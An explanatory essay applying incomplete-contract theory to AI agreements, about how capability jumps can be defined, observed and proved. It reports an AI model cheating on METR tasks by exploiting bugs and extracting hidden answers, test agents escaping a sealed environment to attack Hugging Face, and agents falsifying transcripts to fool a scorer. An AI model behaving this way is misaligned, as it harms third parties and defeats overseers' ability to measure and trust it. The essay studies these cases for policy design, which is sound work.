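# Incomplete contracts and AI agreements: commitments that depend on capabilities outsiders cannot verify

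## Incomplete contracts, and the difference between observing and verifying

An incomplete contract leaves open what the parties must do in some state of the world that matters to them. In economics, a state of the world is a full description of the facts on which the parties' best actions depend, such as prices, costs, the weather and what a rival has just built. The theory developed in the 1980s around questions about firms, such as why one company buys another when it could sign a contract with it instead. Oliver Hart of Harvard University shared the 2016 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for this work.

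Agreements about artificial intelligence face an acute form of the same difficulty. Two countries, or two companies, may want to settle today what each will do if AI systems suddenly become much more capable. A promise of that kind ("if this happens, we will do that") is a contingent commitment. It depends on a capability surprise, meaning a change in what AI systems can do that is larger or earlier than the parties expected when they signed. Such a promise is easy to write but hard to enforce, and contract theory explains fairly precisely why.

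### The complete contract and the real ones

The benchmark is the complete contingent contract, which specifies, without gaps, what each party must do and pay in every state of the world. A court can tell which state has occurred, so the parties have nothing left to dispute. Hart (2017) points out in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that such a contract need not assume honest or hard-working parties. One side may still hide information or shirk, and the contract can include incentives to deal with that.

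Nobody writes contracts like this. Twenty yes-or-no facts already make more than a million combinations, and each would need its own line. Real contracts, Hart writes, "are poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". Jean Tirole, another economist who later won the prize, points out in *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that public mandates are loose too. His example is the United States Department of State, which is meant to promote the country's long-range security and well-being but has no list of the situations it may meet or of what it should do in each.

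Treaties are incomplete too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how arms-control and environmental treaties can end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. It finds none that set out particular criteria for voiding the treaty entirely. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, let either side withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests", but did not specify what those events might be.

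Economists have never agreed on a definition of the incomplete contract. Tirole complained that people can recognize one but not define it, and that each model simply rules out some contracts the parties might otherwise have signed. For AI agreements, the reasons contracts have gaps matter more than the definition.

### Unforeseen, indescribable, unprovable

Tirole lists the usual explanations for why contracts are incomplete: the parties cannot foresee what will happen, writing it all down costs too much, or a court cannot check the facts afterwards. His examples also distinguish failing to foresee an event from failing to describe it, which the list does not clearly do. Foreseeing, describing and verifying are worth treating as three separate problems, because solving one does little to solve the others.

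A contingency is unforeseen when none of the parties thought of it. Tirole admits that he agreed to give the lecture on which his paper is based without thinking through what it would be like, but he doubts that lack of foresight alone can be the basis for the theory of incomplete contracts. In the standard models, the parties choose a contract by comparing what they expect to earn under each one, so they must foresee at least the payoffs, even if they have no idea how the payoffs will come about.

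A contingency is indescribable when the parties see it coming but cannot yet put it into words precise enough for a contract. Hart's example is a power plant that settles next to a coal mine and needs pure coal. There are many possible impurities, and the parties cannot say in advance which of them will matter. Ten years on it turns out to be ash, and at that point anyone can write "low ash content" into a contract. Tirole's example is a research contract. The client knows that some invention may be worth a great deal to it, and neither side can specify the invention, since finding out the specifics is the purpose of the research. (Tirole and Eric Maskin have argued that rational parties can often contract around this obstacle.)

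AI capability poses much the same problem as the research contract. Two governments can easily foresee a system that copies itself from machine to machine without help, or one that does a large fraction of today's office work, but defining such a system is harder. Finke notes that there is no "adversarially robust specification of levels of capability", meaning no definition that holds up when a party with money at stake tries to get around it.

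A contingency is unprovable when the parties know it has happened but cannot demonstrate it to anyone whose opinion counts. Good drafting does not help. Finke also remarks that the signatories may have an unambiguous condition and still lack evidence that all of them trust.

Parties who write a clause about capability jumps have foreseen that kind of event, but they misjudge its size or date. Most of the trouble with such a clause therefore comes from describing the jump and proving that it happened, even though the word "surprise" suggests an unforeseen event. The rest comes from events that nobody thought of. Because no clause can describe these in advance, the parties need a rule about who decides when the contract doesn't cover an event.

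### Who knows, and who can show it

Whether something can be proved depends on who has the information. An example from the field's founding paper, by Sanford Grossman and Hart, can illustrate all the possibilities. In it, a publisher orders books from a printer.

A fact is private when only one party knows it. For example, the publisher hears from booksellers that the book would sell another printing, but the printer does not know this. In AI, a company's internal test results for an unreleased model are private.

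A fact is observable when all the parties to the agreement know it. The publisher has worked with the printer for years and can see that the manager runs the shop badly, and the printer knows it too. Neither could easily prove it to a judge, who would hear two different accounts of what a well-run print shop looks like. Similarly, scientists at two AI laboratories might try each other's newest systems and privately conclude that both can do research unaided, while a panel of outsiders reading the same transcripts could decide either way.

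A fact is verifiable when a party can prove it to a third party whose finding has consequences, such as a court, an arbitrator or a treaty body. The number of copies that left the printing press is verifiable, and so is the number of AI chips in a data centre that inspectors are allowed to enter.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built their model almost entirely on facts that are observable but not verifiable. Two managers each put effort into a joint business. Each sees what the other has done, but a court can see neither the effort nor its benefit, which does not appear in the firms' accounts. The managers therefore cannot write a contract that depends on either. At the start, they can only decide who owns what. Ownership carries the residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. For example, if the contract covers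 one print run and the publisher wants a second, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

The literature on AI treaties causes confusion by using "verification" in a different sense from contract theory's "verifiable". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules. In contract theory, a tool that does only this makes a private fact observable. The fact becomes verifiable when the evidence also convinces an outsider whose verdict matters. If a government will not release a satellite photograph for fear of showing how good its satellites are, what the photograph shows is observable to that government but not verifiable.

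In 1988 Hart and John Moore set out the resulting problem as a timeline. A buyer and a seller sign a contract, and each then spends money or effort that is useful mainly within this relationship. Next, both learn what the goods are worth to the buyer and what they will cost the seller, but the court learns neither. The court can see whether the two then trade. If they don't, as Tirole describes the assumption, the court cannot find out whose fault that was. The contract can therefore set one price for trade and another for no trade. Hart and Moore found that more elaborate contracts may do no better than this pair of prices, because the parties can always renegotiate.

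An agreement to pause AI training has the same difficulty as the trade. Suppose two countries agree to halt their largest training runs if capability jumps. A year later, one announces that the jump has happened, and the other keeps training. An outside body can establish that no halt took place, but it cannot tell whether the second country broke the agreement or the first raised a false alarm.

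### The hold-up problem in numbers

Some of the harm from this comes before anything has gone wrong. Suppose an investment costs 6 and creates a value of 10. It is worth making, because the parties together gain 4. But suppose also that they cannot agree in advance how to divide the 10, because no court could check the facts the division would depend on, so they will bargain over it afterwards with equal strength.

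By then the investor has already spent the 6 and cannot recover it. The two sides have only the 10 to divide, and the investor gets 5, which leaves it with 5 − 6 = −1. An investor who foresees this does not invest, so the gain of 4 is lost even though both sides knew about it. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In an exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare, the investor makes memory chips that fit only one customer's computers, and the firms likewise ignore the sunk cost when they negotiate the price.

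Hart gives a version of this problem that involves a loan. A project costs 100 and will yield 120, and its manager borrows the 100. Halfway through, she threatens to quit, and the project is worth nothing without her. With equal bargaining power, she gets the debt reduced to 60, so a lender who foresees this won't make the loan.

A payment in advance helps only if the investment is verifiable. If the other party pays 3 on proof that the investor has spent the 6, the investor ends with 3 − 6 + 5 = 2, the other party ends with 5 − 3 = 2, and the project goes ahead. Hart accepts this point and adds that his theory therefore needs some part of the investment to be something a contract cannot cover. If nobody can prove that the investor spent the money, the 3 must be paid unconditionally, and an investor who takes it and does nothing has 3, which is better than 2.

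Ownership can restore the incentive to invest when the payment cannot. If the investor owns enough of the equipment to earn 4 from the investment without the other party, the two bargain only over the remaining 6. The investor then gets 4 + 3 = 7, so spending 6 on the investment is worthwhile again. This is why Grossman and Hart emphasized who owns the press.

An AI agreement can fail in the same way before AI capabilities surprise anyone. A country might have to spend 6 on rebuilding its data centres so that foreign inspectors can work there, in return for a partner's restraint once systems become dangerous. After the rebuilding, the partner can reopen the terms. If the first country expects this, it won't rebuild, and an observer may wrongly conclude that it never cared about the danger.

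### When no court can compel

Two companies in the same jurisdiction can take a dispute to a judge, who can rule on the facts they can prove, but countries mostly have no such judge. In 1829 Chief Justice John Marshall of the United States called a treaty "in its nature a contract between two nations", and Scott and Stephan (2006), in *Lessons from Contract Theory*, take the comparison literally. They write that much of international law exists to encourage cooperation that benefits every country, in situations where any single country would gain even more by breaking the rules while the rest comply.

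Such agreements depend mainly on the parties themselves to enforce them. *The Limits of Leviathan* (Scott and Stephan 2006), the book that contains that chapter, argues that in international law, as in much of private contract, parties keep their commitments mostly because of repeat dealings, reputation and a taste for reciprocity. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party keeps it because it would lose more from later retaliation than it would gain from a breach.

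Most proposals for AI agreements also rely on reputation or retaliation for enforcement. Finke assumes, as the pessimistic case, that material penalties would do little to constrain the great powers and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which countries fit their AI chips with features that can show how the chips are being used. The chips would not force countries to comply. A country that broke the rules, or failed to show that it was keeping them, would face retaliation by other means, and the other countries would probably stop complying too.

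"Verifiable" therefore has a weaker meaning between countries. A treaty body can publish a finding but cannot enforce it, and the finding matters if it leads other governments to act, for example by cutting off trade or giving up their own restraint. Guzman's *Design of International Agreements* gives dispute resolution and monitoring roughly this role. Both identify and publicize violations, and a country makes its promise more credible by accepting these mechanisms.

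When an agreement has only two parties, an observable breach may be enough, because the injured country can retaliate on what it has seen without having to prove it to anyone else. Outsiders matter when the injured country needs their help, or when they must judge whether the retaliation was itself a breach. Too much outside enforcement may even be counterproductive. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite studies of individuals in which the threat of coercive sanctions seems to crowd out voluntary cooperation, and they suspect that the same can happen with treaties. They call the claim controversial, and evidence about individuals is only a loose guide to how governments behave.

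### The arithmetic of keeping a promise

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much retaliation can achieve. Two countries have each promised restraint. Each year, both get a payoff of 3 if they both keep the promise and 1 if they both break it. If only one breaks it, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0.

If the two parties meet only once, both break the promise. Each does better by breaking it, whether the other keeps it (5 instead of 3) or breaks it (1 instead of 0), so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

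Now suppose the game repeats every year with no known end, and any breach ends cooperation for good. A country that breaks the promise gets 5 instead of 3 this year, a gain of 2, but then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later year, a loss of 2 each time. Its discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight it puts on next year relative to this one. The later losses therefore add up to 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain of 2 whenever δ is one half or more. Countries that care that much about the future can keep the agreement without a court.

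The threat works only if the other side notices the breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that countries might cooperate only if they can check each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows for the possibility that countries would spend billions of dollars to defeat those checks.

A capability surprise also changes the payoffs. Suppose that a breakthrough raises the one-year gain from a breach from 2 to 8 and changes nothing else. The minimum discount factor that sustains the agreement then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Two countries with a discount factor of 0.7 would comply every year until the breakthrough, then breach in the year for which they wrote the clause. The later losses from a breach may shrink at the same time. Finke observes that reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI keep gaining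 from trade with countries that lack it, and that nobody knows whether they will.

For "if AI capability jumps, we will do X" to bind the parties, they must define what counts as a jump, detect when one has happened, and convince whoever else has to act that it has. They must also still prefer to keep the promise when breaking it would benefit them most.

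## Which facts about AI capability are private, observable or verifiable

The difficulty of these steps depends on which fact the parties write into the commitment. It could be a model's score on a public test, the ability of a model that nobody outside the company has used, or the share of AI research that AI systems now do. It could also be a developer's own finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or an incident that AI agents have caused. Outsiders can check a test score fairly easily, though the score may not settle whether the model has the feared capability. Most of the other facts start out private.

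### Exact scores, unsettled capabilities

In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR had difficulty because the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

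If METR counts those attempts as failures, which is its standard method, the estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours. The estimate rises to 71 hours if METR discards them and to over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement.

Suppose two companies had promised to pause training once any model passed 24 hours. Under METR's standard method, which gives a score of 11.3 hours, the pause would not begin. Under either alternative, it would. The companies could avoid that dispute by writing the standard method into the contract, but METR's 95% confidence interval for that method runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the model could be above or below the threshold. The standard method also gives no credit for tasks on which the model cheated but which it might have solved honestly, and finding a test's hidden answers takes some skill. A model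 that scores 11.3 hours may therefore still have the ability that worried the companies.

METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared with it. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. That may well be right, but it is an expert judgement that another expert could reject.

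Such gaps also arise when cheating is not in dispute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for a model that OpenAI launched in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player must work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built.

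The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above Astra's best score in the Standard harness.

A treaty clause with a threshold of 90% would therefore apply to Astra under one harness and not under the other. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for comparisons because it treats every company's model alike. A country worried about a rival's model would care more about what the model can do with all the help its maker can give it, and the Provider Adapter harness comes closer to measuring that. But ARC Prize, an outside tester, cannot read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so its test relies on a component that only the developer can inspect.

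Measuring a jump is harder still, because it takes two comparable scores. The Next Web found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise. A score can also jump when the model has not changed. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described such a rise for GPT-5.6 Sol. A clause that applied whenever the best score doubled could have taken effect that month without a new model.

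Parties who agree on the harness have still settled only what the model did in the test. ARC Prize calls Astra a step-function change in what leading models can do, but declines to call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the world's work. A court could verify that a model scored 99.9% on a named test on a named day, but honest experts can disagree about whether to infer from that score that the model can run a research programme unaided. The same problem affects any contract that depends on whether a system is AGI, as one between Microsoft and OpenAI did.

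### What only the developer can measure

The capabilities of an unreleased model are private by default, but its developer can share knowledge of them by giving an evaluator access to the model. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

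METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. OpenAI and METR could therefore both know a fact that METR was not free to prove to anyone else. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The share of AI research that AI systems do is private for a different reason. It is a fact about how a company works, which no test of the finished model can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot measure it and that the evidence has to come from within AI companies. As a result, what outsiders know depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

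In September 2026 Anthropic released a figure of this kind, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale behind it, which the research group Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

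Anthropic's model Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. The share was more than 90% at AL3 or above and zero at AL5. Any of these figures could be given as the share of Anthropic's AI research that AI now does, so a commitment to slow down "once AI does half the research" would already apply if the share were measured at AL3, but would be a long way off if it were measured at AL4.

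Choosing a level would not make the figure verifiable. Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. The 26% figure is a public claim about a private fact, and a rival who had to pause because of it, or who was waiting for Anthropic to pause, would have to take it on trust.

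An outsider can sometimes show that such a claim is weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized a survey of how staff used the model, citing its sample size and framing among other problems. Producing a replacement for a company's figure is harder, because it requires access to the company's records.

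### When the developer declares the threshold crossed

Leading developers publish their own danger thresholds and announce when a model reaches one. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. Anyone can prove that OpenAI published this finding, so a commitment such as "the developer will do X if it declares a model High" has a verifiable trigger. But the declaration does not make the underlying ability any easier to prove, and the developer decides whether to make it.

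METR's evaluation only partly supports OpenAI's finding on self-improvement. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol is below its "High" threshold. METR concluded that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold, which is the level above High, so its published conclusion does not establish that the model is below High.

A developer has a reason not to declare that a threshold has been crossed if it must then pause, admit inspectors or share a model. Without lying, it can test less often, choose a harness in which the model does badly, or delay the test until after a launch. Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, so the choice of harness alone could determine whether a model is found to have crossed the threshold. Governments have similar reasons to understate their capabilities, and may also want to keep rivals from learning that a capability is possible.

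A company looking for customers, however, benefits from a high score, and a government may want its rivals to think it is further ahead than it is. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure and says that the model has reached the benchmark's ceiling. The figure is accurate for the harness that produced it, but readers of such an announcement still need to ask what the announcer gains from it.

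### The Hugging Face incident by date

An incident seems easier to prove than a capability because an incident leaves damage behind. In July 2026, AI agents (models that act through software tools with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which evaluates how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The agents escaped through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Much of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

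| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by sharing tips on an improvised message board | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run that is using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
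| 5 July | Responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of Artifactory | Responders, though OpenAI's incident leaders do not grasp the significance of the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it | The public, but nobody knows whose agent it was |
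| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a group of outside researchers publish separate reports | Everyone, in more detail |

For about a week after the attack, nobody knew the most important fact, which model was behind it, so that fact was not even private information. Hugging Face had the better view of the damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a campaign of many thousands of automated actions, which the company had reported to law enforcement, but says that the company did not know which model was responsible. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that the company still had not publicly attributed the attack.

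The two companies solved the problem by combining their records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. When they contacted Hugging Face, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Within a day of a new alert at OpenAI, both companies could observe a fact that neither had known before.

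OpenAI then made the fact public, but many details remained unsettled. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the campaign had lasted.

The outside researchers' report comes closest to verification. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises, during which the company gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, and they took no payment from OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and that about 700 had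 joined the attack.

The researchers looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the redactions they point out. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did that week but must rely on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May.

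That gap would matter a great deal under a treaty or contract. Suppose OpenAI had promised a partner to report any loss of control over its agents within 72 hours of learning of it. If it learned on 20 July, its announcement the next day met the deadline. If the 72 hours began with the discovery on 5 July, the announcement was 13 days late, and if they began with the internal team's observation on 26 May, it was more than seven weeks late. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. An outsider would have to decide which employee's knowledge counted as the company's, and whether that employee had understood the evidence.

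The incident is also not straightforward proof of a capability. OpenAI's report treats it as a demonstration that autonomous agents can work together to attack well-defended systems. But it also says that the agents ran with safeguards switched off, and that their tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the ChatGPT harness and instructions that customers get. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents together reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time to work. Scores from tests of one agent at a time could therefore miss what agents can do together.

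The researchers found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts assessed, mainly by making one command look like another. The agents seem to have wanted to fool an automated scorer, and the researchers saw no sign that they were trying to mislead people. But an inspector who uses such transcripts to establish what happened would still need a second record to check them against.

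### Why private surprises are harder than the textbook case

In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers can bargain over facts that a court cannot verify, because both managers observe them. When an AI capability jumps unexpectedly, usually only one developer knows at first, and sometimes no one does. A partner that does not know about the jump cannot bargain over it or retaliate for a broken promise, and must decide what to infer from hearing nothing.

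If a rival reports no dangerous jump in its AI's capability, that can be weak evidence that none happened. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of such a jump in a given year. The rival notices a jump 80% of the time, reports half of the jumps it notices, and never raises a false alarm. The chance of a reported jump is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8%, and the chance of an unreported one is 12%. A year without a report therefore lowers the partner's estimate of the probability of a jump only from 20% to 0.12/0.92, or about 13%.

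If the rival reported every jump it noticed, the probability of an unreported jump would be only 4%, and silence would lower the partner's estimate to 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. Honest reporting cannot remove this remaining risk, which comes from jumps the rival itself missed. The events of May and June at OpenAI suggest that the risk may not be small.

### Evaluators, auditors and an incident channel

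Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations within the company (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, September 2026), which could narrow both gaps. The evaluators would have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to employees' access. Raj adds that Anthropic wants them to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. They could inspect the records behind the R&D Automation Index, and might notice warnings that a busy on-call team had dismissed.

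This access is a clear improvement on a six-day visit. METR wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol post that an evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are merely learning to evade a company's monitoring, because establishing this requires deep access to internal systems. But the other party to an agreement learns what the evaluator found only if the evaluator may share it, and can prove it to anyone else only if the evaluator may also release the evidence. An agreement could require a short answer, such as whether a model has passed a named test, and keep the technical details confidential. If the developer can block that answer, the other party has to guess why none was given.

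Verification can also be slow. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour and accepts that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. If a commitment requires a pause within days, the parties would have to make the pause depend on those facts and investigate the causes later. Even evaluators with good access will sometimes reach conflicting conclusions about ability, as METR did when it produced three incompatible figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

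Auditors may find facts about procedure easier to verify than facts about capability. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies joined President Trump in signing a White House accord on advanced AI that covers internal controls and an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it had promised and whether the results reached its board. Testing and reporting leave documents, much as chips and training compute leave physical traces, and an auditor can confirm that they happened without anyone having to agree on what a model can do.

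The accord is voluntary, so an auditor's criticism matters only if customers, investors or governments act on it. Two companies could add a consequence by contract, for example by agreeing that if an auditor finds that one of them skipped tests, the other may suspend its obligations. That would make the procedure verifiable between them, though a company could follow every procedure and still fail to detect the jump in capability.

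The closest equivalent between countries is the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced in September 2026 after a summit with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It could help when an incident crosses a border, because each government may then hold part of the record, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. If the two parts match, neither government has to rely on the other's word alone.

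Even with an open channel of communication, a company or government cannot report what it does not know. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. The companies were in touch and both would have wanted to know who was responsible, but OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that its own agents were involved. If a capability has not yet harmed anyone abroad, a government receiving a report about it would have no records of its own to check the report against, and would have to decide whether to believe it.

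## Writing the commitment on a measurable stand-in

Parties who cannot prove a capability jump to an outsider can make their commitment depend on something they can prove. Insurers do this with drought. They can sell a policy that pays out when the nearest weather station records too little rain, so nobody has to judge whether a farmer's crop failed for lack of rain or lack of care. Neither side can dispute the reading, but a farmer whose field stayed dry while a shower passed over the station gets nothing. The rainfall reading is a proxy, a verifiable quantity that the parties write into the agreement in place of the fact that matters.

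In AI the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps that a developer's chips perform in training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers have often obtained more capable models by using more compute, and a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips, which occupy space, draw power and appear in sales records. A limit on compute can also apply before a model is trained, when there is nothing yet to test. Some proxies are much less closely related to capability, such as the $100 billion in profit to which Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI.

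A compute threshold will catch capability jumps that come from a much larger training run than anyone expected, but it will miss those that come from getting more ability out of the same compute. These can come from a better training method or a better way of running the finished model, like the change of settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. If ability always followed compute, rivals who knew each other's compute would seldom be surprised, so surprises are more likely than ordinary progress to come from changes that a compute threshold misses.

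### The cost of missed surprises and false alarms

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a dangerous surprise in a given year. If one happens and the parties keep training, they suffer damage worth 20. If they halt in a year without a surprise, they lose benefits worth 2. Assume that halting in a year with a surprise loses them nothing. They agree to halt whenever a proxy passes a threshold, which it does in 80% of the years with a surprise and 10% of the years without one.

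| Commitment | Cost of missed surprises | Cost of needless halts | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0.1 × 20 = 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Always halt | 0 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Halt when the proxy passes the threshold | 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18 | 0.58 |

Even this imperfect proxy cuts the expected cost by more than two-thirds. The parties would halt in 17% of years (8% with a surprise and 9% without), so more than half of all halts would be needless. This would make the agreement unpopular, and companies that lost money in those years would point it out. The clause is still worth having because a missed surprise costs ten times as much as a needless halt.

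The result depends heavily on the figure of 20 for the cost of a missed surprise. With the same proxy, which misses one surprise in five, the clause has an expected cost of 0.18 plus one-fiftieth of the cost of a missed surprise. If a missed surprise costs more than 81, that total exceeds 1.8, the expected cost of halting all the time, so the parties do better to always halt.

### A ban at 10^24 operations

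People who think missing a surprise could lead to human extinction will therefore tend to want an unconditional limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task.

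The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, regardless of what AI systems can do at the time. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also gives a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the training a model gets after its main run.

Developers have already trained models past the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. The draft sets the ceiling this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous ability, and because too high a ceiling could do enormous harm. Its drafters consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so in the example's terms they put the harm from a missed surprise far above 81.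 A critic who puts it at 20 could accept everything they write about compute and still prefer a halt that begins only when triggered.

Below the ceiling, the compute figure determines only which runs experts review, and the draft leaves room for their judgement. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a monitored run on site. The coalition's technical body can then ask for data on the model at set points during training, and can pause the run if it finds something alarming.

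### A presumption at 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to prove, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can contest this.

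The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

A rebuttable presumption like this one puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has most of the private information. This can reduce false alarms, and halving them in the worked example would lower the expected cost from 0.58 to 0.49. But some developers would also persuade the authority to clear a dangerous model. Each percentage point of surprises missed this way adds 0.02 to the expected cost, so the benefit is gone once the share of surprises that the proxy and the authority together catch falls from 80% to 75.5%.

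The right to rebut is therefore useful only if the authority is hard to fool. The Commission can demand documents and fine developers. Two rival countries have no such authority above them, and either could file a rebuttal just to gain time while its training continued.

### Why parties leave contingencies out

The worked example assumes that the clause costs nothing to write. Horn, Maggi and Staiger (2010), in *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts*, drop that assumption. In their model of trade agreements, contracting is costly, so the best agreement available may leave gaps that the parties could have filled but decided were not worth the expense. Horn and colleagues argue that these costs help explain several features of real trade agreements.

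In the AI example above, the contingent clause has an expected cost of 0.58, compared with 1.8 for the unconditional halt, so the contingency is worth 1.22 to the parties. If defining the proxy, bargaining over the threshold and setting up the checks would cost them more than 1.22, they should leave the contingency out and halt unconditionally.

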